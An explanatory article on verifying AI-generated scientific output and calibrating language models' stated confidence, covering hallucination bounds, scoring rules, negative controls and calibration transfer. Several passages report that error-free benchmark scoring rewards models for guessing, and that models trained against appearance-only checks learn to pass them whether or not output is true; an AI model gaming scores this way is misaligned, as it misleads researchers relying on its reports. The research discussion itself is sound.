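# Verifying AI-generated scientific content and the calibration of generative models' confidence

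## What has to be verified, and what calibrated confidence means

Generative models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text, images or measurements and produce similar material. Scientists use them to write code and prose, fill gaps in datasets, make figures, draft proofs and draw conclusions from results. Anyone who relies on this output needs to verify it, that is, to find out whether it is correct. When nobody can do that, the next best thing is a trustworthy estimate of how likely it is to be correct. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

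*Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI* (Blau, Cerf and colleagues, 2024), an editorial in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), divides responsibility for verification between the people who use generative models and the people who make them. Verification is one of its five principles, alongside disclosure and attribution, documentation of AI-generated data, ethics and equity, and continuous monitoring with public engagement. Under this principle, scientists are responsible for the accuracy of the data, imagery and inferences they draw from the models, and must validate these by appropriate methods and disclose the evidence. Model makers must disclose how far their systems can confirm the truth of what they generate. Where nobody can verify the content, the output should include "clear, well-calibrated assessments of confidence".

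The editorial sets out norms from 24 experts, several of whom declared ties to Google, Microsoft or Alphabet, and contains no data. It does not explain how a model maker could show that confidence is well calibrated on claims that nobody can verify. The question was still open in September 2026, when the National Academies was forming its Standing Committee on Use of AI in Science, whose remit includes how validation changes with different uses of AI.

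The volume of AI-generated papers makes verification pressing. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of automated research by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes one system that wrote complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. It found that, at every stage of research, AI can often produce plausible output faster than it can establish that the output is correct.

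### How a generative model produces output

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Those probabilities come from training. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers show the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. This produces a base model. In post-training, developers make the base model useful in conversation by training it further on chosen datasets and rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. For mathematics and code, they also reward answers that pass a test of correctness.

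Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that next-word prediction, the objective used in pre-training, optimises plausibility rather than correctness. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains what this means for life scientists using a model, which predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts.

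In an earlier version of the same work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the correct date is in autumn. Researchers call such an error a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. One question to one model can't establish an error rate, but it shows the mechanism. The model spread its probability over many dates and each run drew a different one, so a user who asked only once would have seen a single definite date and no sign of the alternatives.

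Newer systems include AI agents, which are models that can plan steps and operate other software. An agent may search a database or run a program, and the output does not depend on what the model rates as plausible. But the model still writes the sentence that reports the output, so it can present a correct number as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. This error is called misattribution.

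Models that generate images or physical data often use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until the result resembles the training examples. Because the target is again resemblance, a convincing microscope image may not correspond to any real specimen.

When a user asks how sure a model is and it replies "90%", that figure is also generated text. It is separate from the model's internal probabilities, and nothing in the sampling procedure ensures that it matches how often such answers are right.

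### Generated data, text and inferences

An independent check is a test whose result depends on the world, a record or a proof, not on how convincing the output looks. Self-verification, in which a model judges its own output without new outside information, does not qualify. A claim's origin does not show whether it is true. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) draws on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone arrived at a claim and the grounds for accepting it. A conjecture from a language model can be sound, but it needs the same support as any other conjecture.

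**Generated data** stand in for observations. Examples are a simulated weather field, a synthetic patient record, or the label that a language model assigns to a survey answer. The direct check is to take the real reading, or have a person label the same answer, and compare the two. What counts as agreement depends on the use. A forecast of tomorrow's rainfall at one station is right or wrong on its own, but a synthetic patient corresponds to no real person, so only the statistics of a whole set of synthetic patients can agree with those of real ones.

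Guidance differs on whether synthetic data belong in research. *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, written for computational biology, tells researchers not to let generative AI create or modify primary data or figures, and to produce results with scripts that others can audit. One reason it gives is that chatbots respond strongly to the wording of a request, so a researcher who asks for a smoother plot may alter the result without leaving a usable record. Blau and colleagues accept synthetic data if scientists label them so that nobody mistakes them for observations. The stricter rule suits raw experimental results but would make little sense for a weather model, whose purpose is to generate values that nobody has measured yet.

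**Generated text** includes summaries, descriptions of methods and references. It is checked by source lookup, which establishes whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. A bibliographic database quickly shows whether a source exists, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends taking references from such databases instead of letting a model write them freely. The paper gives the language model Galactica as a cautionary example. Galactica fabricated references even though its training set held some 48 million scientific papers and related items, and its public demonstration went offline shortly after release.

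Checking whether a source supports a claim takes longer, because somebody has to read the source. Retrieving sources does not guarantee that they support the generated text. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2023 audit of commercial generative search engines, which found that citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences.

**Inferences** are the steps from data to a conclusion or from premises to a theorem. Several checks apply, and they establish different things.

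- Rerunning the code shows that a reported number follows from that code and those data. It leaves open whether the code does what the paper describes, and Kong and colleagues note that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm.
- Replication, in which researchers collect new data or build the analysis afresh, tests the conclusion itself. It also costs the most.
- Proof checking, by a person or by a program such as Lean, establishes that a conclusion follows from its premises. In other sciences, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), formal deduction usually cannot settle validity on its own.

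Most of these checks depend on provenance, the record of which source, run or measurement a number or claim came from. Database researchers have worked on such records for decades, and the W3C, the web's standards body, has a standard model for them called PROV. A survey that *Beyond fabrication* cites found that released AI research systems seldom expose the intermediate outputs, logs or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random draws) that a checker would need. Even a complete record doesn't show that a result is correct, because a flawed experiment can be fully documented. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) separates systems that store the history of a result from a layer that would record how evidence and assumptions support a claim.

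### Calibration, Brier score and discrimination

A model is calibrated if, among all the claims to which it gives probability $p$, a fraction $p$ are true. *CALIBER* (2026) writes this as

$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid p_i = p) = p,$$

where $c = 1$ means that the claim is correct. The definition concerns sets of claims. One false claim at 90% counts for little against a model's calibration, since one in ten such claims ought to be false.

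Suppose that a model makes 100 claims, gives each a probability of 90%, and 72 turn out to be true. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 18 percentage points. With varied confidence, researchers sort the claims into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

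where $n_b$ is the number of claims in bin $b$, $N$ the total, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the share of true claims in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ the average confidence there. Here a single bin holds everything, and the ECE is 0.18.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

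Each true claim costs $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each false one $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the score is $0.72 \times 0.01 + 0.28 \times 0.81 = 0.234$. Lower is better. Had the model stated 72% throughout, it would have scored about 0.202. The difference is no accident. If a share $q$ of the claims is true and the model always states $p$, the score works out as

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for miscalibration, here $0.18^2 = 0.0324$. It is zero only when $p = q$, so a model cannot improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule. The second term, 0.2016, reflects how mixed the outcomes are, and a model cannot reduce it by changing the single confidence level it applies to all the claims.

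A model that states 72% confidence in every claim is calibrated if 72% of its claims are true, but its confidence doesn't help a reader tell the true claims from the false ones. The ability to separate them is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains this measure as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

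The table adds two invented models with the same 72 true claims. Both give a higher probability to 60 claims, 54 of them true, and a lower probability to the other 40, 18 of them true.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 claims | 0.18 | 0.234 | 0.50 |
| 72% on all 100 claims | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 claims, 45% on 40 | 0 | 0.153 | 0.77 |
| 99% on 60 claims, 90% on 40 | 0.234 | 0.239 | 0.77 |

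The model in the last row has the worst Brier score of the four, although it ranks the claims as well as the model above it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it ignores what the stated probabilities mean. That is fair when someone must act on a single probability. But a scientist with time to check only 40 claims out of 100 would rather have the model that states 99% and 90% than the one that states 72% throughout, because its ranking shows which claims to check. The scientist can also use claims with known answers to correct that model's probabilities, reading 99% as 90% and 90% as 45%, but no such correction can make a constant 72% distinguish between claims.

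ECE and the Brier score also require a clear unit to score. A paragraph of generated text may contain six claims, one of them half right, and somebody has to decide what the single confidence figure refers to and what counts as correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that all these measures need a correctness label for every example. Assigning those labels requires ground truth, the correct answer or real measurement against which to score the output. Blau and colleagues ask for calibrated confidence in the very cases where ground truth is missing.

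### Why the truth may be out of reach

Ground truth can be missing for different reasons, and what a scientist can do about it depends on the reason.

Some claims cannot be checked yet. The outcome of next winter's influenza season will be known in spring, so evaluators can record a forecast's stated probability now and score it later. This works less well for a climate projection to 2080, because the model and its users will no longer be around.

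Other claims can be checked individually, but checking all of them would be too expensive. A laboratory cannot synthesise all 100,000 candidate compounds that a model proposes, but it can make 200. Those 200 form a checked sample, a subset for which people or instruments have established the ground truth. If the laboratory chose them at random, it can use them to infer something about the rest.

Some claims can't be checked because no record of the answer exists. Kalai and colleagues give the example of unlisted birthdays, which no web search will find. In science, the equivalent is an instrument setting that nobody logged or a specimen that someone threw away. More time or money would not help. Researchers can only test the model on similar questions whose answers can be checked, and argue that the questions are similar enough for the results to carry over.

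Finally, there are claims that no expert can judge, such as a very long argument that crosses several specialities, or an answer to a question on which competent people disagree. There may be plenty of evidence about such a claim but no reliable label saying whether it is correct, so a calibration score based on reviewers' opinions measures agreement with the reviewers. A proof-checking program can check a mathematical claim if someone puts it into a form the program accepts, but most other claims can't be checked this way.

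### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theoretical results hold for any model that meets their assumptions, but whether a real system meets them has to be tested empirically. Statistical methods can correct a result based on generated data and give it an error margin, if the checked sample was drawn as the method requires. Controlled experiments measure how well models check themselves and how far their confidence departs from their accuracy. These experiments nearly always use questions with known answers, where users least need a model to state its confidence.

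Comparisons with measurement test a model's stated uncertainty against instrument readings, but only for the quantities and conditions that were measured. Audits count errors in published papers and working tools, so they describe actual practice, but they omit any errors the auditors miss. Surveys record what scientists report doing about AI output, while reader studies show what they catch when someone plants an error or mixes generated material with real. A case report can prove that a particular success or failure is possible and show in detail which check established it, but it can't give a rate because published cases are seldom typical.

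## Theory: why convincing output is weak evidence and why models err confidently

When ground truth is missing, readers tend to judge an output by how convincing it looks. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a false output would look just as convincing. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) bases a theoretical account of AI-generated false positives in science on this frequency. Separate work in learning theory explains why language models produce convincing falsehoods.

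### Evidence as a ratio of two probabilities

Let $T$ mean that an output achieves what it claims to achieve, and $C$ that its evaluators find it convincing. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$\frac{\Pr(T \mid C)}{\Pr(\neg T \mid C)} = \frac{\Pr(T)}{\Pr(\neg T)} \times \frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \neg T)}.$$

The left side is the odds that the output is correct, given that it looks convincing. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which reflect what the field knew beforehand. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a convincing appearance should change those odds. If 90% of correct outputs and 1% of incorrect ones look convincing, the ratio is 90. If 90% of incorrect outputs look convincing too, the ratio is 1 and the appearance provides no evidence.

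True outputs usually look convincing, so the numerator, the probability that a true output convinces, is near 1. Most of the variation comes from the denominator, the probability that a false output convinces. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative models raise this probability. Somebody used to have to write the fluent prose or draw the detailed figure that made a false result look convincing. A model trained to produce plausible output can do this with almost no human effort, whether or not the claim is true.

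Kamitani and Shirakawa use invented values to illustrate how readers can overestimate the evidence that a convincing output provides. A reader sees an output as one hit among a million possibilities and assumes that the chance of a false hit is one in a million. But the model's outputs cluster in a small, convincing part of that range, and it produces a convincing output one time in 50 even when the target is absent. They describe such a model as having 50 effective options. If true outputs look convincing 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is $0.9/0.02 = 45$, whereas the reader's assumption implies 900,000.

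Reporting the best of several attempts lowers the ratio further. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one looks convincing without the target is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 0.33,$$

and the ratio falls to $0.9/0.33 \approx 2.7$. This calculation leaves the numerator at 0.9, although a true claim would also benefit from 20 attempts. Correcting for that raises the ratio only to 3.0.

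The table shows the consequences if one such claim in ten is true to begin with, which means prior odds of 1 to 9.

| Situation | Chance that a false output convinces | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reader imagines | 0.000001 | 900,000 | 99.999% |
| 50 effective options, one attempt | 0.02 | 45 | 83% |
| 50 effective options, best of 20 attempts | 0.33 | 2.7 | 23% |

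After about 35 attempts, a researcher would find a convincing output more often than not with nothing there to find.

Leakage has a similar effect. If the answers get into the material used to train or evaluate a model, the model can reproduce them without the ability being tested. Suppose a tenth of attempts go through a leaked route, which gives a convincing output half the time when the target is absent. The denominator for a single attempt then rises from 0.02 to $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.068$, and the ratio drops from 45 to 13.

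Nor does a large gallery of good examples help much if they share a model and an analysis. For $n$ results with a correlation of $\varrho$ between them, the effective number is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\varrho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.1, 100 results count as about 9 independent ones, and 1,000 results as about 10.

None of these figures measures a real system. The one-in-a-million baseline is an assumption about what audiences believe, and Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that a competent evaluator would measure chance performance instead. They also concede that their definition of effective options is the one most favourable to their thesis, and that there is no unique way to count the analyses a researcher might have tried. In fields where studies often miss real effects, the numerator matters as well. The argument therefore doesn't provide a general discount to apply to AI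 output. Its practical use is to show that readers need to know how often the same procedure produces convincing output when the claim is false.

### Whether a model can add evidence by grading itself

An obvious response is to have a model judge its own output. Kamitani and Shirakawa answer with the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. They picture research as a one-way chain that runs from the target to the primary data, from the data to an exhibit such as an image or a written claim, and from the exhibit to a judgement. If each step depends only on the one before it,

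$$I(T; \text{primary data}) \ge I(T; \text{exhibit}) \ge I(T; C),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A model that sharpens a blurred micrograph adds no information about that particular cell, however crisp the result. If the same model then rates the sharpened image 9 out of 10, the rating is a function of the image and adds nothing either.

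The theorem is sound, but its conclusion holds only if the judge has access to nothing except the exhibit. A judge with reference answers or a new measurement can check the exhibit against them, and Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that such a judge can be a useful screen. Repeated sampling also provides some information beyond the exhibit. In the birthday example, the three different dates show that the model has no settled answer. But this information comes from the model's training, so if the training text repeats a mistake often enough, the samples will give the same wrong answer.

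The inequality also doesn't account for the work needed to extract information. For example, the claim that 91 is prime contains, in the theorem's terms, all the information about whether it is true, because the answer follows from the number itself. But a reader who hasn't tried dividing by 7 may not know that the claim is false. A model that tries the small divisors will find that $7 \times 13 = 91$ and correct the claim without any new data.

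Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, one. The extra steps used only information already in the question, though the comparison doesn't test self-correction because R1 is a different model.

Checking a proof or calculation can therefore provide more evidence than a quick look. Suppose that a reader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 50% of faulty ones at a glance, but 90% and 5% after checking line by line. A correct proof is then 1.8 times as likely as a faulty one to pass the glance, and 18 times as likely to pass the check. Both judgements use the same text, and neither exceeds the limit in the theorem. Kamitani and Shirakawa allow for this when they write that later processing can avoid losing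 information. Their stronger statement, that self-grading adds no evidence, applies when a model judges whether an image matches a specimen it cannot observe, but not when it looks for a mistake in algebra.

Experiments are needed to establish whether real models find their own errors. A judge that shares the generator's blind spots may miss the generator's errors, and Kamitani and Shirakawa cite evidence that models recognise and prefer their own text.

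### Negative controls

Kamitani and Shirakawa's first remedy is to measure the denominator with a negative control. The researcher runs the whole procedure on a case where the effect is known to be absent and counts how often a convincing result still appears. Suppose a model reads gene-expression data and writes a conclusion about which genes distinguish patients from healthy volunteers. Shuffling the labels "patient" and "healthy" destroys any real link between the genes and the labels. If the model still writes a persuasive account of the shuffled data in a third of runs, its account of the real data deserves little weight.

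The control has to include every choice the researcher made in the real analysis. If the published result was the best of 20 attempts, the control must also take the best of 20. In the running example, a control limited to single attempts would give a false-positive rate of 2%, when the procedure's actual rate is 33%, equivalent to 3 effective options instead of 50.

A clean result is also weaker evidence when it comes from few runs. If 60 control runs produce no convincing output, the true rate could still be as high as 5% at the 95% confidence level. With a numerator of 0.9, that supports a likelihood ratio of at least 18, but not one of 1,000.

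Sometimes researchers can use a test that false claims seldom pass. A sound proof checker accepts no invalid derivation, so by design a false formal statement has no chance of passing. Errors can still come from the translation of the original claim into formal terms, the axioms or a bug in the checker. Testing a claim against data collected after the model's training, or in an experiment with criteria fixed in advance, offers similar protection. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that developers must not train a model against such a test if it depends on appearance alone, because the model will learn to pass it whether or not its output is true.

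Negative controls have limits. Researchers can't always remove the target and leave everything else unchanged. When seen images are reconstructed from brain scans, a realistic picture can appear with hardly any contribution from the brain signal, and a badly chosen comparison image can hide this. A control also tests only the kind of absence it creates. Shuffling the labels reveals a model that finds patterns in noise, but not one that has picked up a real difference between two hospitals that supplied the samples.

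### Why a good predictor of text produces false facts

A wrong birthday has the same form as a right one, so the date alone gives a reader no evidence that it is correct (a likelihood ratio of 1). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) shows why a model trained to predict text can be expected to produce wrong dates, even if every statement in its training data is true.

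Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from other facts, such as that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. People post sentences like this, so a good predictor must assign some probability to ones it has never seen. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and false combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber true ones. Nearly all the probability it assigns to unseen statements of this kind therefore goes to false ones.

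The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, approximates how much probability the predictor must reserve for the next observation being new. It is the share of observations in a sample that occurred exactly once. If many facts appeared only once in the training data, many others are probably missing from it.

Kalai and Vempala turn this into a bound. For any training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

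$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. Suppose there are a million documents, $\widehat{MF}$ is 20%, and a million false statements are possible for every true one. The last two terms subtract 0.0003 and 0.007, so at least 19.3% of the model's output is false, less its miscalibration.

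The proof assumes an unchanging world, independently drawn documents with at most one fact each, no errors in the training data and a model that writes without a prompt. It also assumes that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, although weaker versions of the result relax this. Most of these simplifications favour the model, and Kalai and Vempala expect real conditions to make hallucination more likely. The equal-likelihood assumption is an exception, because if people have predictable habits, a model can learn them and do better than the bound suggests.

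"Calibration" here means that the model generates pieces of information about as often as they occur in natural text, which differs from the calibration of stated confidence. A model could produce false birthdays at the rate in the theorem and still, if asked, correctly put its chance of being right at 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can have one property without the other. If a model always states 0% confidence, its stated confidence has no calibration error when it is always wrong and the largest possible error when it is always right. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the well-calibrated assessments of confidence that Blau and colleagues ask for.

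### From generating statements to classifying them

The later work by Kalai and colleagues covers errors in general and extends the analysis to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". It links generation to the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid.

The classification test draws half of its items from error-free training text and half at random from the set $E$ of plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for every language model,

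$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test, and $V$ is the set of valid statements. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration only at the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

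The proof deals with the two kinds of classification mistake separately.

- **False statements above the threshold.** Each makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
- **True statements at or below the threshold.** The test gives each of them half its training probability, so together they have twice as much probability in the training text as they contribute to the classification error. A calibrated model must put about that much of its own output below the threshold. At most $|V|/|E|$ of this can fall on true statements, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest falls on errors.

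With prompts, the middle term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.0055. A model that misclassifies 10% of the test items must then have a wrong-answer rate of at least 19.5% minus $\delta$.

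A base model's $\delta$ is likely to be small. If it were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together would lower the pre-training loss, and training normally makes such easy improvements. But a small $\delta$ is a weak property, since a model that gave every text the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero.

The same reduction gives a sharper version of the earlier result about arbitrary facts. A singleton is a prompt that receives an answer exactly once in the $N$ training examples, and the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. If the right answers are random and independent across prompts, then for any training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

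$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to prompt $c$. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact bound is lower. It gives 18.0% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for a million, before subtracting $\delta$, and for 10,000 examples it guarantees nothing. They also prove that a calibrated algorithm exists whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be improved much for large datasets. According to the paper, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

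By the same reasoning, a base model should be unreliable on a reading that appears in only one supplementary table, or on a detail from the minutes of a single meeting. Fabricated references need another explanation, because publications tend to appear repeatedly (on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers) and should therefore have a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be a poor fit, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

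The trigram model, an old type of language model, shows how a poor fit alone can force errors. It predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

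### When a wrong answer should cost points

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

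$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

by answering. This is positive exactly when $p > t$, so answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. When $t = 0$, errors cost nothing and any answer with some chance of being right beats abstaining.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
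| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The rule has a close connection with the Brier score. An equivalent version gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and $t$ for abstaining. If a model answers whenever its confidence $p$ exceeds $t$, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{y}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}(p-y)^2,$$

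where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term is half the Brier penalty. Testing a model at many thresholds therefore rewards the same accurate confidence as asking for a probability and scoring that directly.

Most benchmarks use a threshold of zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave some. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

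They propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it, and they report an experiment in which this made a simple abstention method beneficial for leading models from four developers. They acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Good behaviour on such a test might therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

The survey of benchmarks establishes what the scores reward, but not how much of the remaining hallucination results from that reward, because Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, so they can see directly how developers use benchmarks but also have a stake in the diagnosis. Penalties also have practical limits. They set how confident a model should be before it answers, but an overconfident model will misjudge its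 chance of being right, and scoring it still requires questions with known answers.

### Whether abstention and retrieval escape the bounds

A model can escape these bounds by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it also doesn't reproduce the distribution of ordinary text, so its $\delta$ is large and its error rate can be zero under the theorem. They therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, and limit that conclusion to base models.

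Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text is not enough. A base model would learn to abstain about as often as such examples appear in the text, and the bound for arbitrary facts already allows for them. The model has to abstain on the particular questions where it lacks the answer, which means answering fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work that shows a related trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output.

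Retrieval affects each result differently. The inequality between generation and classification holds for any system that produces text, including one that searches first, but searching can make valid statements easier to recognise and so lower the error rate that the inequality requires. The singleton bound assumes that the system learned only from its training examples, which is not true of a system that searches outside sources. Kalai and Vempala note that even a database built entirely from the training data can help, because it stores facts that the model did not retain from training.

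The scoring argument still applies when a model can search for information. If a search finds nothing, a benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing. Searching may not help with miscalculations either.

The bounds are also hard to apply to longer scientific text. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a ten-page summary with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. Their categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" also exclude partial answers, such as giving the season of a birthday but not the day, which may be the most useful honest answer a model can give.

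## Theory: what can be known about calibration when no answers are available

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 claims that nobody can check. The confidence figures would be the same whether all the claims were true or none were. The ECE could be anything from 0, if 90 of the claims are true, to 0.9, if none are. Calibration compares confidence with outcomes, so judging it without outcomes requires other information. Researchers have tried using similar questions with known answers, a second model that they trust, the logical relations between claims, and agreement among several models.

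### Why more unlabelled data do not help

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled cases can't be worked out without assuming something about how they differ from a set of labelled cases. This is true even for someone who knows everything about the labelled cases and exactly what the new ones look like.

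An invented example shows why. A model classifies tissue samples from a single marker. Half of the labelled samples are diseased, and the marker appears in 90% of the diseased samples and 60% of the healthy ones. The model answers "diseased" with 60% confidence when the marker is present and "healthy" with 80% confidence when it is absent, and it is perfectly calibrated. In a new set, the marker appears in 84% of samples instead of 75%. Two explanations fit:

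- **The marker is more common but predicts disease as well as before.** The answer "diseased" is still right 60% of the time and "healthy" 80%, so the overall accuracy is 63% and the ECE is 0.
- **Disease is more common, and the marker appears at the old rates among diseased and healthy samples.** In that case 80% of the new samples are diseased. The answer "diseased" is now right 86% of the time and "healthy" only 50%, so the overall accuracy is 80% and the ECE is 0.26.

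Statisticians call the first situation covariate shift and the second label shift. Nothing in the unlabelled samples distinguishes them. Garg and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of change.

If only the prevalence of the disease has changed, a scientist can estimate the calibration error without new labels. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) does this by reweighting the existing labelled cases to match the new prevalence. But the scientist needs other evidence that only the prevalence has changed, because the samples can't show it.

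### Transfer from questions that have answers

Researchers usually calibrate a model on questions with known answers and assume that the calibration also holds for other questions. One method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Another, isotonic regression, fits a rising curve that converts each level of confidence into the accuracy observed at that level.

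The model from the first section states 90% confidence and is right 72% of the time, so after calibration its users read 90% as 72%. If the uncheckable questions are harder and the model is right on only 40% of them, the corrected figure is still 32 percentage points too high. The corrected figure is more accurate than the original 90%, but the calibration has given users a reason to trust it.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured this effect with school-level mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly answered 82% of the problems in GSM8K and 35% of those in the harder GSMHard. They used the average probability of the tokens in the final answer as the model's confidence and corrected it with isotonic regression. The table shows the resulting ECE. The transfer figures are calculated from the changes they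 report.

| Correction fitted on | ECE on GSM8K | ECE on GSMHard |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.166 | 0.622 |
| GSM8K | 0.056 | 0.413 |
| GSMHard | 0.355 | 0.064 |

A correction from the easier set removed about a third of the error on the harder one. Someone who had only GSM8K answers would have measured an ECE of 0.056, without knowing that it was 0.413 on the harder set. A correction from the harder set increased the error on the easier one. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) had already demonstrated this danger. Using a correction from another model can be even worse. Ma and colleagues took a correction fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and applied it to Llama's answers on the same set, which raised Llama's ECE from 0.166 to 0.624.

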